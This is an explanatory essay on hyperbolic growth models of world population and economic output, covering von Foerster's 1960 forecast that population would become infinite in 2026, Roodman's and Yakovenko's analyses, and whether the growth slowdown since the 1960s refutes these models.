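# Does the slowdown in world growth since the 1960s refute hyperbolic growth models?

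## What is a hyperbolic growth model, and what happened to world growth after the 1960s?

In a hyperbolic growth model, the percentage growth rate of a population or an economy rises as it gets larger. Projected forward, such a model reaches infinity at a finite date, called the blow-up date. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected that world population would reach infinity in November 2026. Researchers have since fitted hyperbolic models to estimates of world population and of gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. The models fit the record of roughly the last ten thousand years well but the last half-century poorly. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. GWP growth stopped accelerating around the time of that peak.

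People who study the long-run record disagree about what this post-1960s slowdown means. It could refute the models outright, it could be a pause like earlier ones, or it could mean that the models depended on a condition (more output leading to more people) that held for millennia and then lapsed. The dispute affects forecasts about artificial intelligence, because the long record of acceleration is one reason to take very fast future growth seriously. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman (2020) argues that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion will follow, with AI as its most plausible cause.

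### Fixed and shrinking doubling times

Exponential growth means a constant percentage growth rate and therefore a constant doubling time. An economy that starts at size 1 and doubles every hundred years has size 2 after one century, 4 after two and 8 after three, and so on for as long as anyone cares to calculate. In a hyperbolic economy each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 25 and the fourth 12.5:

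| Year | Size, exponential economy | Size, hyperbolic economy | Growth rate per year, hyperbolic economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 1% |
| 150 | 2.8 | 4 | 2% |
| 175 | 3.4 | 8 | 4% |
| 187.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 8% |
| 200 | 4 | infinite | infinite |

The waiting times of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on add up to 200 years, so the economy doubles infinitely many times before year 200, the blow-up date. Nobody thinks a real economy would get there, as something outside the model would have to limit growth first. During the first century the two economies are hard to tell apart because their sizes never differ by more than about 6%. A few decades of smooth growth far from the blow-up date are therefore compatible with either kind of model, and the case for hyperbolic growth has to rest on very long records.

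Those records do look much more like the hyperbolic economy. *Historical economic growth trends*, a short analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, finds that growth rates over the whole record span five orders of magnitude, which no constant rate can approximate. In *The World Population Singularity*, Downey fits estimates of world population from 10,000 BCE to 1950 well with a formula that has only two constants, in which population in millions equals 300,000 divided by the number of years left until 2100. At the growth rate this formula implies for 10,000 BCE, population would take about 8,000 years to double, compared with about 5,000 years at the rate for 5000 BCE and 1,455 years at the rate for year 0. The fit is loose before about 4000 BCE, and the last points before 1950 lie above the curve and rise more steeply than it does. Downey found the formula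 by trial and error and knew of no earlier work that proposed it, although von Foerster's group had published a slightly more general version in 1960. Because both searches led to the same curve, the shape does seem to be in the population estimates, but this is little evidence that the estimates are right.

### The equation, its solution and the 1/g rule

The general model has one equation,

$$g = sY^{B}$$

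where $Y$ is the size of the economy (or the population), $g$ is its growth rate, and $s$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent $B$ is the scale effect, which measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If $B = 0$, size drops out, the growth rate is always $s$, and growth is exponential. Any $B$ above 0 gives hyperbolic growth. The solution is

$$Y(t) = \left[sB(t_c - t)\right]^{-1/B}$$

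where $t_c$ is the blow-up date. As $t$ approaches $t_c$ the bracket shrinks to zero, and because the exponent is negative, $Y$ goes to infinity.

The most useful fact about this model concerns $1/g$, the reciprocal of the growth rate, which comes out in years (growth of 2% a year gives $1/g = 50$). From the equation, $1/g = Y^{-B}/s$. Now $Y$ grows at rate $g$, so $Y^{-B}$ shrinks at rate $Bg$, and $1/g$ must shrink at that same proportional rate. The absolute fall per year is therefore

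$$\frac{1}{g} \times Bg = B.$$

So $1/g$ falls by exactly $B$ every year, whatever the size of the economy. Two formulas follow. Since $1/g$ has to fall to zero, the blow-up comes $1/(Bg)$ years from now. And growth reaches some higher rate $g_1$ after

$$\frac{1/g - 1/g_1}{B}$$

years. The hyperbolic economy in the table has $B = 1$ and starts at 0.5% growth, so $1/g$ is 200 at the outset, and the blow-up arrives 200 years later, as it should. AI Impacts provides another check. Its estimates correspond to a $B$ of 0.5 to 0.75, and it puts the blow-up about 200 years away for an economy growing at 1% a year; the formula gives 200 years for $B = 0.5$ and 133 for $B = 0.75$.

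The preferred estimate for GWP in Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), is $B = 0.55$. With that value, the growth rate doubles when $Y^{0.55}$ doubles, which happens when $Y$ rises by a factor of $2^{1/0.55}$, or about 3.5. The world economy would therefore have to become about three and a half times as large for growth to go from 3% to 6%. Each doubling of GWP takes about 68% as long as the last one, compared with half as long in the table.

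Growth still becomes dramatic within a lifetime. Starting from 3% growth, $1/g$ is about 33, and the blow-up comes after $33/0.55$, or roughly 61 years. Growth reaches 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive growth", after about 55 years, so rates look fairly ordinary for nearly all of the wait. Starting from 5% growth instead, the blow-up comes after 36 years, about a quarter of a century sooner. The predicted date therefore depends heavily on which year's growth rate goes into the formula.

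The 1/g rule ignores two terms that Roodman's full model adds to the equation: a constant rate of depreciation and a random shock at every moment. Depreciation hardly matters for the modern period, because Roodman's estimate of it (from a series that starts a million years ago) is about 0.004% a year. It matters a great deal for the Stone Age, when growth was that slow. The shocks need more discussion, because with them the model produces a range of possible histories instead of a single curve.

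### Why size might raise the growth rate

The usual explanation for the pattern is the population feedback, a loop in which more output supports more people, more people have more ideas, and better ideas raise output. Growth accelerates because people can share ideas in a way they cannot share land. Any number of farmers can use the same method of ploughing at once, so a single discovery can raise productivity everywhere. The economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses whose discoveries benefit everybody. In 1993 Michael Kremer, building on a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, turned the idea into an equation for population alone. He assumed that income per person stays at subsistence level, so every gain in productivity turns into extra people, which gives the hyperbolic equation above.

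Roodman's essay illustrates the acceleration with a worked example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double the first three inputs. If technology stays the same, output doubles, because the economy has in effect copied itself. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. The next generation then has four times as much to reinvest, so each of the four inputs grows by four units, from 2 to 6. This tripling of inputs multiplies output by nine, from 4 to 36, compared with a fourfold rise the generation before. The acceleration would disappear if technology stood still or grew at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy could influence.

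Standard growth theory made this last assumption for decades. In Robert Solow's model of the 1950s, technology and the labour force grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model, and the economy settles down to constant growth. Roodman objects that the model produces constant growth because the modeller assumed it. Once output can feed back into every input, growth is steady only if the parameters balance exactly, and the typical path either explodes or decays. This is a reason to take hyperbolic models seriously as economics, but only if output still feeds back into every input. Recent history casts doubt on the link from output to population.

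The same loop explains why estimates of GWP before 1800 are mostly estimates of population. Nobody measured world output in antiquity, so Roodman builds his series by multiplying population by income per person. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so income per person hardly changed. For 10,000 BCE he uses 4 million people at $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), which gives $1.6 billion. For the years 1, 1000 and 1500 he uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures of $467, $453 and $566 per person. In these estimates, income per person rose about 40% over eleven and a half millennia, and nearly all the rest of the growth in GWP came from population growth.

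Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population between the dates for which he has income figures. He notes that this makes income per person fall from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose then because fewer workers shared the same land. The population figures are also uncertain. Published estimates rarely differ by more than about 30%, but this is partly because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

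When Roodman shrank or inflated the old observations in line with their uncertainty, his estimate of $B$ moved only between about 0.49 and 0.62, so the acceleration does not depend on any particular ancient number. But because of how the GWP series is constructed, a good fit to GWP and a good fit to population are nearly the same evidence for the period before 1800. They become distinct only in the last two centuries, when incomes took off.

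### Population growth since 1900

By Maddison's estimates, world population grew by less than 1% a year in the first half of the twentieth century, and at about twice that rate or more after 1950. Growth peaked in the 1960s, though sources differ on the year. Roodman puts the peak at 2.1% in 1968, while Our World in Data, a site that compiles long-run statistics, puts it at 2.3% in 1963. The World Bank's series, in FRED's *Population Growth for World*, has 2.12% in 1963, 2.05% in 1968 and 2.08% in 1970, which looks more like a plateau than a peak. The same series has only 1.36% for 1961, and the jump over the next two years is probably partly due to China's recovery from famine. The argument over hyperbolic models doesn't depend on whether the peak was in 1963 or 1968.

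The growth rate has since fallen about 60% from its peak and is still falling. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which reproduces the UN's current figures, gives a world population of about 8.3 billion in 2026, growing at 0.83% a year. The rate is projected to drop to 0.5% by 2046 and turn negative in the 2080s. The UN (2024) expects the population to reach a maximum of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. These figures come from the UN's 2024 revision, which is still the latest. According to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter article on demography and the UN, budget cuts have delayed the next revision from 2026 to 2027, and births in countries such as Thailand and Chile have meanwhile fallen faster than the UN assumed. If the next revision changes anything, it will probably move the population peak earlier.

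Downey describes population since 1950 as growing linearly, meaning that the world adds roughly the same number of people each year. The growth rate is then inversely proportional to population, so $B = -1$. A hyperbolic model requires $1/g$ to fall every year, but in the official figures for world population it rose from about 48 years in 1968 to about 120 years now. That is a rise of roughly 1.25 a year, compared with 1 a year under linear growth, so population growth has been slightly slower than linear. Over this period, the relationship between population size and growth rate has therefore been negative, whereas a hyperbolic model requires it to be positive.

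### GWP growth since 1900

By Maddison's estimates, world output grew about 2% a year between 1870 and 1913, and a little more slowly through the two world wars and the Depression. Between 1950 and 1973 it grew close to 5% a year, far faster than in any earlier period and faster than in any later one. Since 1973, growth has been near 3%, or somewhat higher when statisticians weight countries by purchasing power, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. In Roodman's series, which uses purchasing power, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7% a year.

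The latest figures are still in the range of recent decades. According to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. A single year is a poor guide to a trend, and 2026 is unusual because it combines a war-driven rise in oil prices with heavy spending on AI. In KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, names investment in AI infrastructure as a key factor keeping growth near 3%. This boost comes from building the infrastructure, and so far it has been too small to lift world growth above its recent range.

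World growth is about as fast as it was a generation ago. If $B$ were still 0.55, the doubling of GWP between 2000 and 2019 would have raised the growth rate by almost half.

A hyperbolic curve can fit GWP history well and still miss recent growth this badly because the fit concerns levels, and levels respond slowly to growth rates. A curve with $B = 0.55$ and a blow-up date of 2047, which is roughly the line that Roodman draws through the data, comes within about a tenth of the actual $73.6 trillion for 2019. But by the 1/g rule its growth rate in that year is 6.5%, about twice the real one. In 1965 the curve implies growth of about 2.2%, while the world managed something like 5%. The postwar boom put GWP ahead of the curve, and slower growth since then has erased that lead. The curve's growth rate does not pass the 3% to 4% that the world has actually achieved until the 1990s. The comparison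 favors the model somewhat, since Roodman fitted the line to data that run through 2019, and the slow decades have already pushed its blow-up date back. Still, the gap between GWP and the model opened later than "since the 1960s" suggests, and it will widen quickly if growth stays near 3%.

Slower population growth accounts for most of the slowdown in GWP growth, which is approximately population growth plus growth in output per person. In the 1960s, GWP growth was 5%, with about 2.1 points from population and 2.9 from output per person. With the IMF's forecast of 3.1% for 2026, the split is about 0.8 and 2.3. Population thus accounts for about two-thirds of the fall, or more than four-fifths if the comparison uses 2025's growth of 3.5%. This decomposition doesn't show why growth in output per person fell. In the population feedback, a smaller increase in people also means fewer new ideas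 later, so slower population growth could have caused some of that fall too.

### Frontier growth

Growth in world output per person combines frontier growth and catch-up growth. Frontier growth is growth in the most productive countries, which have to invent or adopt new methods to grow. Catch-up growth occurs in poorer countries that can adopt methods already used elsewhere, and it fades as the gap closes, as it did in Japan. Roodman regards frontier growth as the only possible source of permanent growth in world output per person.

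At the frontier, growth in output per person has had no slowdown comparable to the one in population growth, and it has not accelerated for a long time either. In the United States, output per person has grown by 1.7% a year on average since 1820, and Roodman describes the record of the leading Western economies as remarkably steady. Growth has been faster in some periods than in others, but a hyperbolic model with any sizeable scale effect would predict a several-fold rise in the rate over two centuries. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of output per person. This does not fit well with a simple version of the population feedback, in which fewer new people should mean slower progress. It fits better if progress depends on everyone, in any country, whose ideas reach the frontier. The steadiness is also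 a problem for the view that steady growth is natural, because it needs its own explanation, and Roodman finds none as simple as the explanation for acceleration.

If output per person in the leading countries was growing at about the same rate in 1960 as in 1900, the rise in GWP growth between those dates must have come from faster population growth and from more countries starting to catch up. Population growth has since slowed, and countries can catch up only until they reach the leaders. This is why the conventional forecast, which Roodman presents as the view to test, is that GWP growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century.

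| Series | Growth rate then | Growth rate now | 1/g then and now, in years | Acceleration ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 2.1% (1968) | 0.83% (2026) | 48, now 120 | 1960s |
| GWP | about 5% (1960s) | 3.1% (2026 forecast) | 20, now 32 | about 1970 |
| US output per person | 1.7% (average since 1820) | no clear change | about 59 throughout | before 1900 |

How well a hyperbolic model fits the record therefore depends heavily on which series it describes. Von Foerster's group modelled population, where growth has been falling for almost sixty years. Roodman models GWP, where growth was above his curve for a generation before it fell below. A hyperbolic model of output per person at the frontier would already have fitted poorly by 1900.

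## When did the 1960 forecast of infinite population fail?

World population fell behind the 1960 projection in about 1993, and most accounts give that as the year the forecast failed. But population had been growing more slowly than the projection required since about 1975. The growth rate was a reason to doubt the forecast from then on, even though the number of people still seemed to confirm it throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

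### What von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They started from the usual model of a biological population, in which growth slows as numbers rise because animals compete for food. Fruit flies in milk bottles behave roughly like this. The three argued that humans might be different because people can communicate and form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole species acts as one player in a game against nature. More people would then make a stronger coalition, and growth would speed up. They made the growth rate proportional to $N^{1/k}$, where $N$ is population and $k$ is a constant to estimate from data. This is the hyperbolic model with a scale effect of $B = 1/k$.

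They found 24 published estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and dropped those that seemed to copy other estimates. They also left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. They then chose the curve that made the squared errors as small as possible:

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The curve typically misses the estimates by about 7%. The margin of error on the blow-up date is 5.5 years either way. Since $k$ is 0.99, $B$ is about 1.01, so the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to population. The growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the blow-up date, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 10% in 2017. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

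"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also claimed that earlier rulers could have predicted the blow-up date from the population evidence of their day, with Charlemagne coming within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These errors are measured from 2026.87, which was itself a forecast, so at most they show that the estimate had settled down by 1960, not that it was right.

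### How seriously they meant it

The choice of Friday, November 13, 2026 as the exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted constant of 2026.87 matches several days in mid-November, and its margin of error was 5.5 years, so the data gave no reason to prefer the 13th.

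According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to a warning and did not believe that the population would become infinite in 66 years. The *Science* paper's subtitle makes the projection conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. Its last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, perhaps through heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

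But von Foerster did defend the mathematics as a description of the past. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, used von Foerster's papers to show that he alone wrote the replies to critics that *Science* printed under all three names. MacEachern also writes that von Foerster never returned to human demography. That seems to be wrong, since Umpleby's *The scientific revolution in demography* (1990) cites a 1966 report by von Foerster called "The Numbers of Man, Past and Future".

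Demographers were mostly hostile to the forecast. In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that events would prove it unreliable in record time, as quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), but its population figures took decades to fail. Others objected, correctly, that population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. This rules out only the last year and a half of the projection, because the curve's doubling time stays above nine months until about 2025.

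### The curve against the actual population

The formula predicts a population for every year, so it is easy to check. The actual populations in the table are UN estimates, and the growth rates are annual averages since the row above.

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Actual compared with curve | Growth, curve | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above | | |
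| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below | 8.9% | 1.2% |

The curve was too low from the start. In 1960, when the paper came out, the world already had about 8% more people than the formula gives. That percentage gap was more than half as large as the one in 1975.

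The percentage gap between population and the curve changes each year by the difference between their growth rates. The lead therefore widened while population grew faster than the curve and shrank once population grew more slowly. Population was furthest ahead of the curve just as its growth rate was falling below the curve's.

The forecast failed in about 1974 or 1975, when world population growth fell below the rate the curve predicted. In 1970 the population was growing at 2.08% a year on the World Bank's figures, against 1.74% for the curve. By 1976 the order had reversed. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz wrote in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977) that a population just passing 4 billion would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at the then-current rate of increase. That implies growth of about 1.8% a year, while the curve had reached 1.95%. From 1970 to 1990, population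 rose by some 43%, according to The Garrett Hardin Society, and the curve rose by 54%.

Both well-known follow-ups compared population size with the forecast. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists them as James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (*Science*, July 1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Serrin found the forecast on schedule. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) also describes it as on track through 1973, although population that year was about 12% above the curve. Umpleby compared the actual 1980 population, 4.414 billion, with 3.969 billion on the curve, a lead of 11%. His comparison appears in EIKE's *Es ist soweit! Laut Science Magazine* (2026), a post on a climate-sceptic site, but its numbers agree with the formula.

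Serrin and Umpleby were right about the size of the world's population, which in 1987 was still above the forecast, though by less than a tenth. But by then the forecast curve required growth of about 2.5% a year, and the population was growing at about 1.8%, so the lead lasted only about six more years.

The formula gives 5.56 billion people for mid-1993 and 5.73 billion for mid-1994, and the UN's estimates cross the curve between those dates. *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026), a reprint of an article by MacEachern, says that population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (2010), by the mathematician Brad Willms, says that population was still ahead at the halfway point, which he puts in 1994. The two accounts differ by less than the uncertainty in the population count.

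MacEachern also says that the equation did better than most demographers throughout the 1970s and 1980s. That may well be true of population size, but it is weak evidence for the model, because the equation's growth rate was too low until the mid-1970s and too high afterwards. By 1993 the two errors had cancelled out, so the equation gave almost exactly the right population even though its growth rate was about twice the actual rate (3% against about 1.5%).

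### How much the choice of test matters

The forecast of population size fails even under a generous test. By 1998 population was more than 7% below the curve, a larger gap than the typical error of the original fit. If the blow-up date is made later by the full 5.5-year margin of error, with the other constants unchanged, population still falls below the curve in about 2004. In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people, a total the original curve predicted for late 2004.

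Growth rates give an earlier warning, but they are noisier. The World Bank's unusually low figure for 1961, for example, is below the 1.5% that the curve required that year. A test based on single years would have rejected the forecast within months of its publication and accepted it again by 1963, when growth was above 2%. A fair test of growth needs several years of data, and by the early 1980s growth had been below the curve for most of a decade.

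Each year's growth rate also implies a blow-up date. Under the 1/g rule, the years remaining until then are 0.99 divided by the growth rate. The 1963 rate implies 2010, the 1970 rate implies 2018, Keyfitz's rate for 1976 implies 2031 and the current rate of 0.83% implies 2145. If the model held, this date would stay the same, but since 1970 it has moved later by more than two years for every year that passed.

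Willms added the data from 1960 onward, refitted the model, and found that the data no longer supported it. He proposed S-shaped curves instead, which level off at the largest population the planet can sustain. Those curves have five free constants, so a better fit is not much evidence for them.

Moving the blow-up date can also restore the fit to population size. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, reports a reasonably good match with a date of around 2100 and $k = 1.17$. But that curve's growth rate rises from about 0.85% in 1963 to about 1.6% now, while the actual rate fell from above 2% to about 0.8%. A fit this good to population size is therefore very weak evidence about whether growth is hyperbolic.

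### The date passes

The formula gives 131 billion people for mid-2025, as NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) noted. Most coverage in November 2026 repeated MacEachern's date of 1993 for the forecast's failure, but some experts consulted by reporters placed it earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), relaying ABC News, reports that the economist Javier Birchenall said the figures made sense until around the 1980s. It also reports that the demographer Peter McDonald said fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. If he is right, a 66-year projection could come true only by luck, whatever equation it used.

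The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster had been right about the past but wrong about the future, according to Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander had already put the end of the pattern much earlier, in 1960, the year the paper appeared, in an essay on von Foerster carried by the SSC Podcast (2019). That date is hard to defend on either test, because growth stayed above the curve for more than a decade after 1963.

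### Yakovenko's reanalysis

Cohen's "right looking back" is open to question too. Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the whole record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and concluded that the hyperbola which points to the 2020s began only around 1700. He divides history into four periods:

| Period | Growth | Blow-up date of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | exponential, about 0.04% a year | none |
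| 3000 BCE to 1700 | rate rises slowly with population | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | hyperbolic, and much faster | 2030 |
| after 2000 | slows towards a peak in 2030 | none |

One equation covers the first three periods:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{N}{C}$$

The growth rate is the sum of a constant part, $1/T$, and a part proportional to population. Growth is close to exponential while the population is small and the constant part dominates, but as the population grows the second part takes over and the equation becomes the hyperbolic model with $B = 1$. Up to 1700, Yakovenko's fit has $T = 2{,}800$ years (the abstract has 2,080, apparently a slip), and the two parts are equal at a population of 390 million, which the fitted curve reaches in 1191. After 1700 the same equation fits only with new constants. $C$ falls to about a quarter of its old value, so a population of a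 given size adds about four times as many people a year.

Von Foerster's group took one hyperbola to describe two thousand years of population growth, but on Yakovenko's account it describes only about three hundred. Yakovenko's analysis also contradicts the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I, because the curve that best fits the data before 1700 reaches infinity eleven centuries too late. The exact dates deserve little weight, since the two analyses use different population estimates and the early ones are poor, but the change in the pace of growth around 1700 is large.

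Yakovenko attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in a nearly straight line with population between 1700 and 2000, by about 18 parts per million for each extra billion people. But more people burn more fuel, so we would expect a straight line even if fuel had done little to raise population.

To show how the hyperbola ended, he plots $1/N$ instead of $N$. A hyperbola with $B = 1$ then becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the blow-up date. The data bend away above the line after 2000, and he describes the bend with a formula borrowed from quantum physics, where two energy levels can approach each other and then turn aside without meeting (an "avoided crossing"):

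$$\frac{1}{N} = \frac{\sqrt{(2030 - t)^2 + 32^2}}{C}$$

Long before 2030, the 32 hardly changes the ordinary hyperbola. Near 2030 it keeps $1/N$ from reaching zero, and population peaks at $C/32$, or 8.23 billion. Population then falls as fast as it rose, back to 5.8 billion by 2062. In this formula, population always takes at least 64 years to multiply by $e$ (about 2.7). Yakovenko suggests that this limit comes from the length of a human life, arguing that a whole society cannot change much faster than its members live and die.

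Yakovenko also considers a rival formula by the physicist Sergei Kapitza, in which the number of people added each year peaks at the blow-up date and population then levels off without falling. Kapitza put that peak in 2007 and later moved it to 2000. Yakovenko rejects the formula because the straight line reaches zero in 2030, which matches neither year.

His own formula matches world population to within about 8% from 1960 on, and much more closely since 2010. It does worse on the growth rate, which it has peaking at about 1.6% in 1998. The actual rate peaked above 2% in the 1960s and had been falling for decades by 1998. His own constants also suggest that his date for the end of hyperbolic growth is too late, because the correction to the hyperbola is already large well before 2000. Without it, his hyperbola gives 3.5 billion people in 1960 and 8.5 billion in 2000, when the world had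 3.0 and 6.2 billion.

The forecast of a peak in 2030 already looks doubtful. The UN's figure for 2026 is above the forecast maximum of 8.23 billion, and population is growing at 0.83% a year, more than twice the formula's rate. Yakovenko fitted the World Bank's series, which runs slightly lower than the UN's, but at current growth rates that series will also have passed the maximum by now. He allows that the peak could come a decade or two late, which would still be well before the mid-2080s peak in the UN's central projection. So far the formula's population figure is off by less than 2%, so it would still pass a test based on size alone.

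## What would count as refuting a hyperbolic model?

The failure of the 1960 forecast refutes one curve, for which von Foerster's group had fixed the pace, scale effect and blow-up date in advance. Hardly anyone still defends that curve. People who argue about whether "the hyperbolic model" has survived the slowdown usually mean something looser, which could be any of at least five claims.

| Claim | Could the slowdown refute it? |
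|---|---|
| Population or GWP follows a particular curve to infinity on a particular date | Yes, and it has refuted the 1960 curve |
| The growth rate is proportional to size (B = 1) | Yes |
| The growth rate rises with size on average (B above 0) | Only if B is large enough to explain the earlier record, and only after allowing for random shocks |
| The growth rate rose with size until the twentieth century | No |
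| The growth rate rises with size as long as more output leads to more people | Only if that link still held during the slowdown |

### Proportional growth and rising growth

If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever size doubles. World population has risen from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion, so it should now be growing at about 5% a year instead of 0.83%. Kremer's estimate of B for population was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, but Roodman notes that it comes from data that stop in 1960, just before fertility fell worldwide. B = 1 never described GWP well. Roodman's estimate for GWP is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so it is nine standard errors below 1.

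The weaker claim, that B is somewhere above 0, is harder to test. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette 2001) points out that any positive exponent, however small, leads to a blow-up. Suppose B is 0.05. An economy that grows 3% a year today would grow 3.2% a year in 50 years, and its blow-up would be almost 700 years from now. Fifty years of data could never distinguish that acceleration from steady growth.

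But a B that small could not explain the past acceleration. GWP has grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE, and its growth rate has risen roughly a hundredfold, from about 0.04% a year (Yakovenko's figure for early population growth) to between 3% and 4%. For size to account for that rise, B has to be at least 0.4. The record since 1973 fits only a much smaller B. If GWP growth rose from 3% to 3.5% over those five decades, 1/g fell from about 33 to 29, which gives a B of about 0.09 by the 1/g rule. With a B of 0.4, growth would have risen from 3% in 1973 to more than 8% now.

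The slowdown can't show that B is exactly 0, but it could show that no single value of B large enough to explain past growth has applied throughout. Whether it does depends on how far random shocks could have pushed growth away from the model's predicted path.

Whether the slowdown refutes a hyperbolic model also depends on how much of the evidence comes from the last half-century. Johansen and Sornette expect a singularity around 2052, and they note that population growth peaked only about 80 years before that, or 4% of the period they study. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argued that accelerations tend to arrive on a timescale set by the current doubling time, so a test should count doublings rather than years. World population has doubled about 4.8 times since the year 0, and about 1.2 of those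 doublings have come since 1970, so by this count the slowdown covers a quarter of the record. Doublings are the better unit for a model in which size drives growth, because calendar time has no role of its own in the equation.

### Claims with an end date or a condition

The slowdown cannot refute some versions, because they claim hyperbolic growth only up to a cutoff date. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes growth as hyperbolic from the year 1 to 1973. Over that period, output per person above subsistence grew along with population, so world output rose roughly with the square of population. If that relation still held, output per person would be growing about as fast as population, but today it grows nearly three times as fast (2.3% against 0.8%). Because the claim stops in 1973, only evidence from before then could count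 against it. A claim limited to the past also gives no forecast. The end date is a little suspicious, because 1973 is when the postwar boom ended.

In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, discusses the growth models he finds most plausible. In these models, each new idea takes more effort than the last, so steady growth needs a steadily growing population. The absence of any rise in growth since 1880 is therefore consistent with them. But the same models predict accelerating growth if more output leads to more people. A period in which more output led to more people but growth did not speed up would refute this prediction. The years since 1968 can't test it, because output kept rising while population growth fell. Most of the periods that can test it are before 1800, where the data are worst.

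A model can also include the condition from the start. In Lee's 1988 model, which Kremer adapted, better technology slows population growth, and this can account for the fall in fertility since the 1950s. Growth in Lee's equations can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite, so someone could accept that growth has risen with size and still reject the blow-up. But Lee published the model two decades after population growth peaked, so it did not predict the fall in fertility.

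### What Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed about

Garfinkel's post tests a claim, taken from Kremer, that from the start of farming until the twentieth century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. He found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution could just as well have been a one-off transition.

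Christiano's arithmetic in the comments shows that the apparent acceleration in growth depends heavily on a few estimates for the ancient world. If the world grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would mean 13,000-fold growth. The standard figures, from 4 million people to around 300 million, give only about 75-fold growth, so growth must have been much slower in the earlier period. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low, and the world only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, and most of the acceleration between the two periods disappears.

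In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B is 1, when the question is whether B is above 0. An economy with a B of 0.55 would also reach infinite size in finite time, so readers could mistake evidence against proportional growth for evidence against accelerating growth in general. Roodman also objected that nobody could assign a p-value (the probability of data at least this far from the prediction if the claim were true) to growth that "tended to be roughly proportional" to size. The phrase doesn't specify how large the departures from proportionality can be, or how they behave over time.

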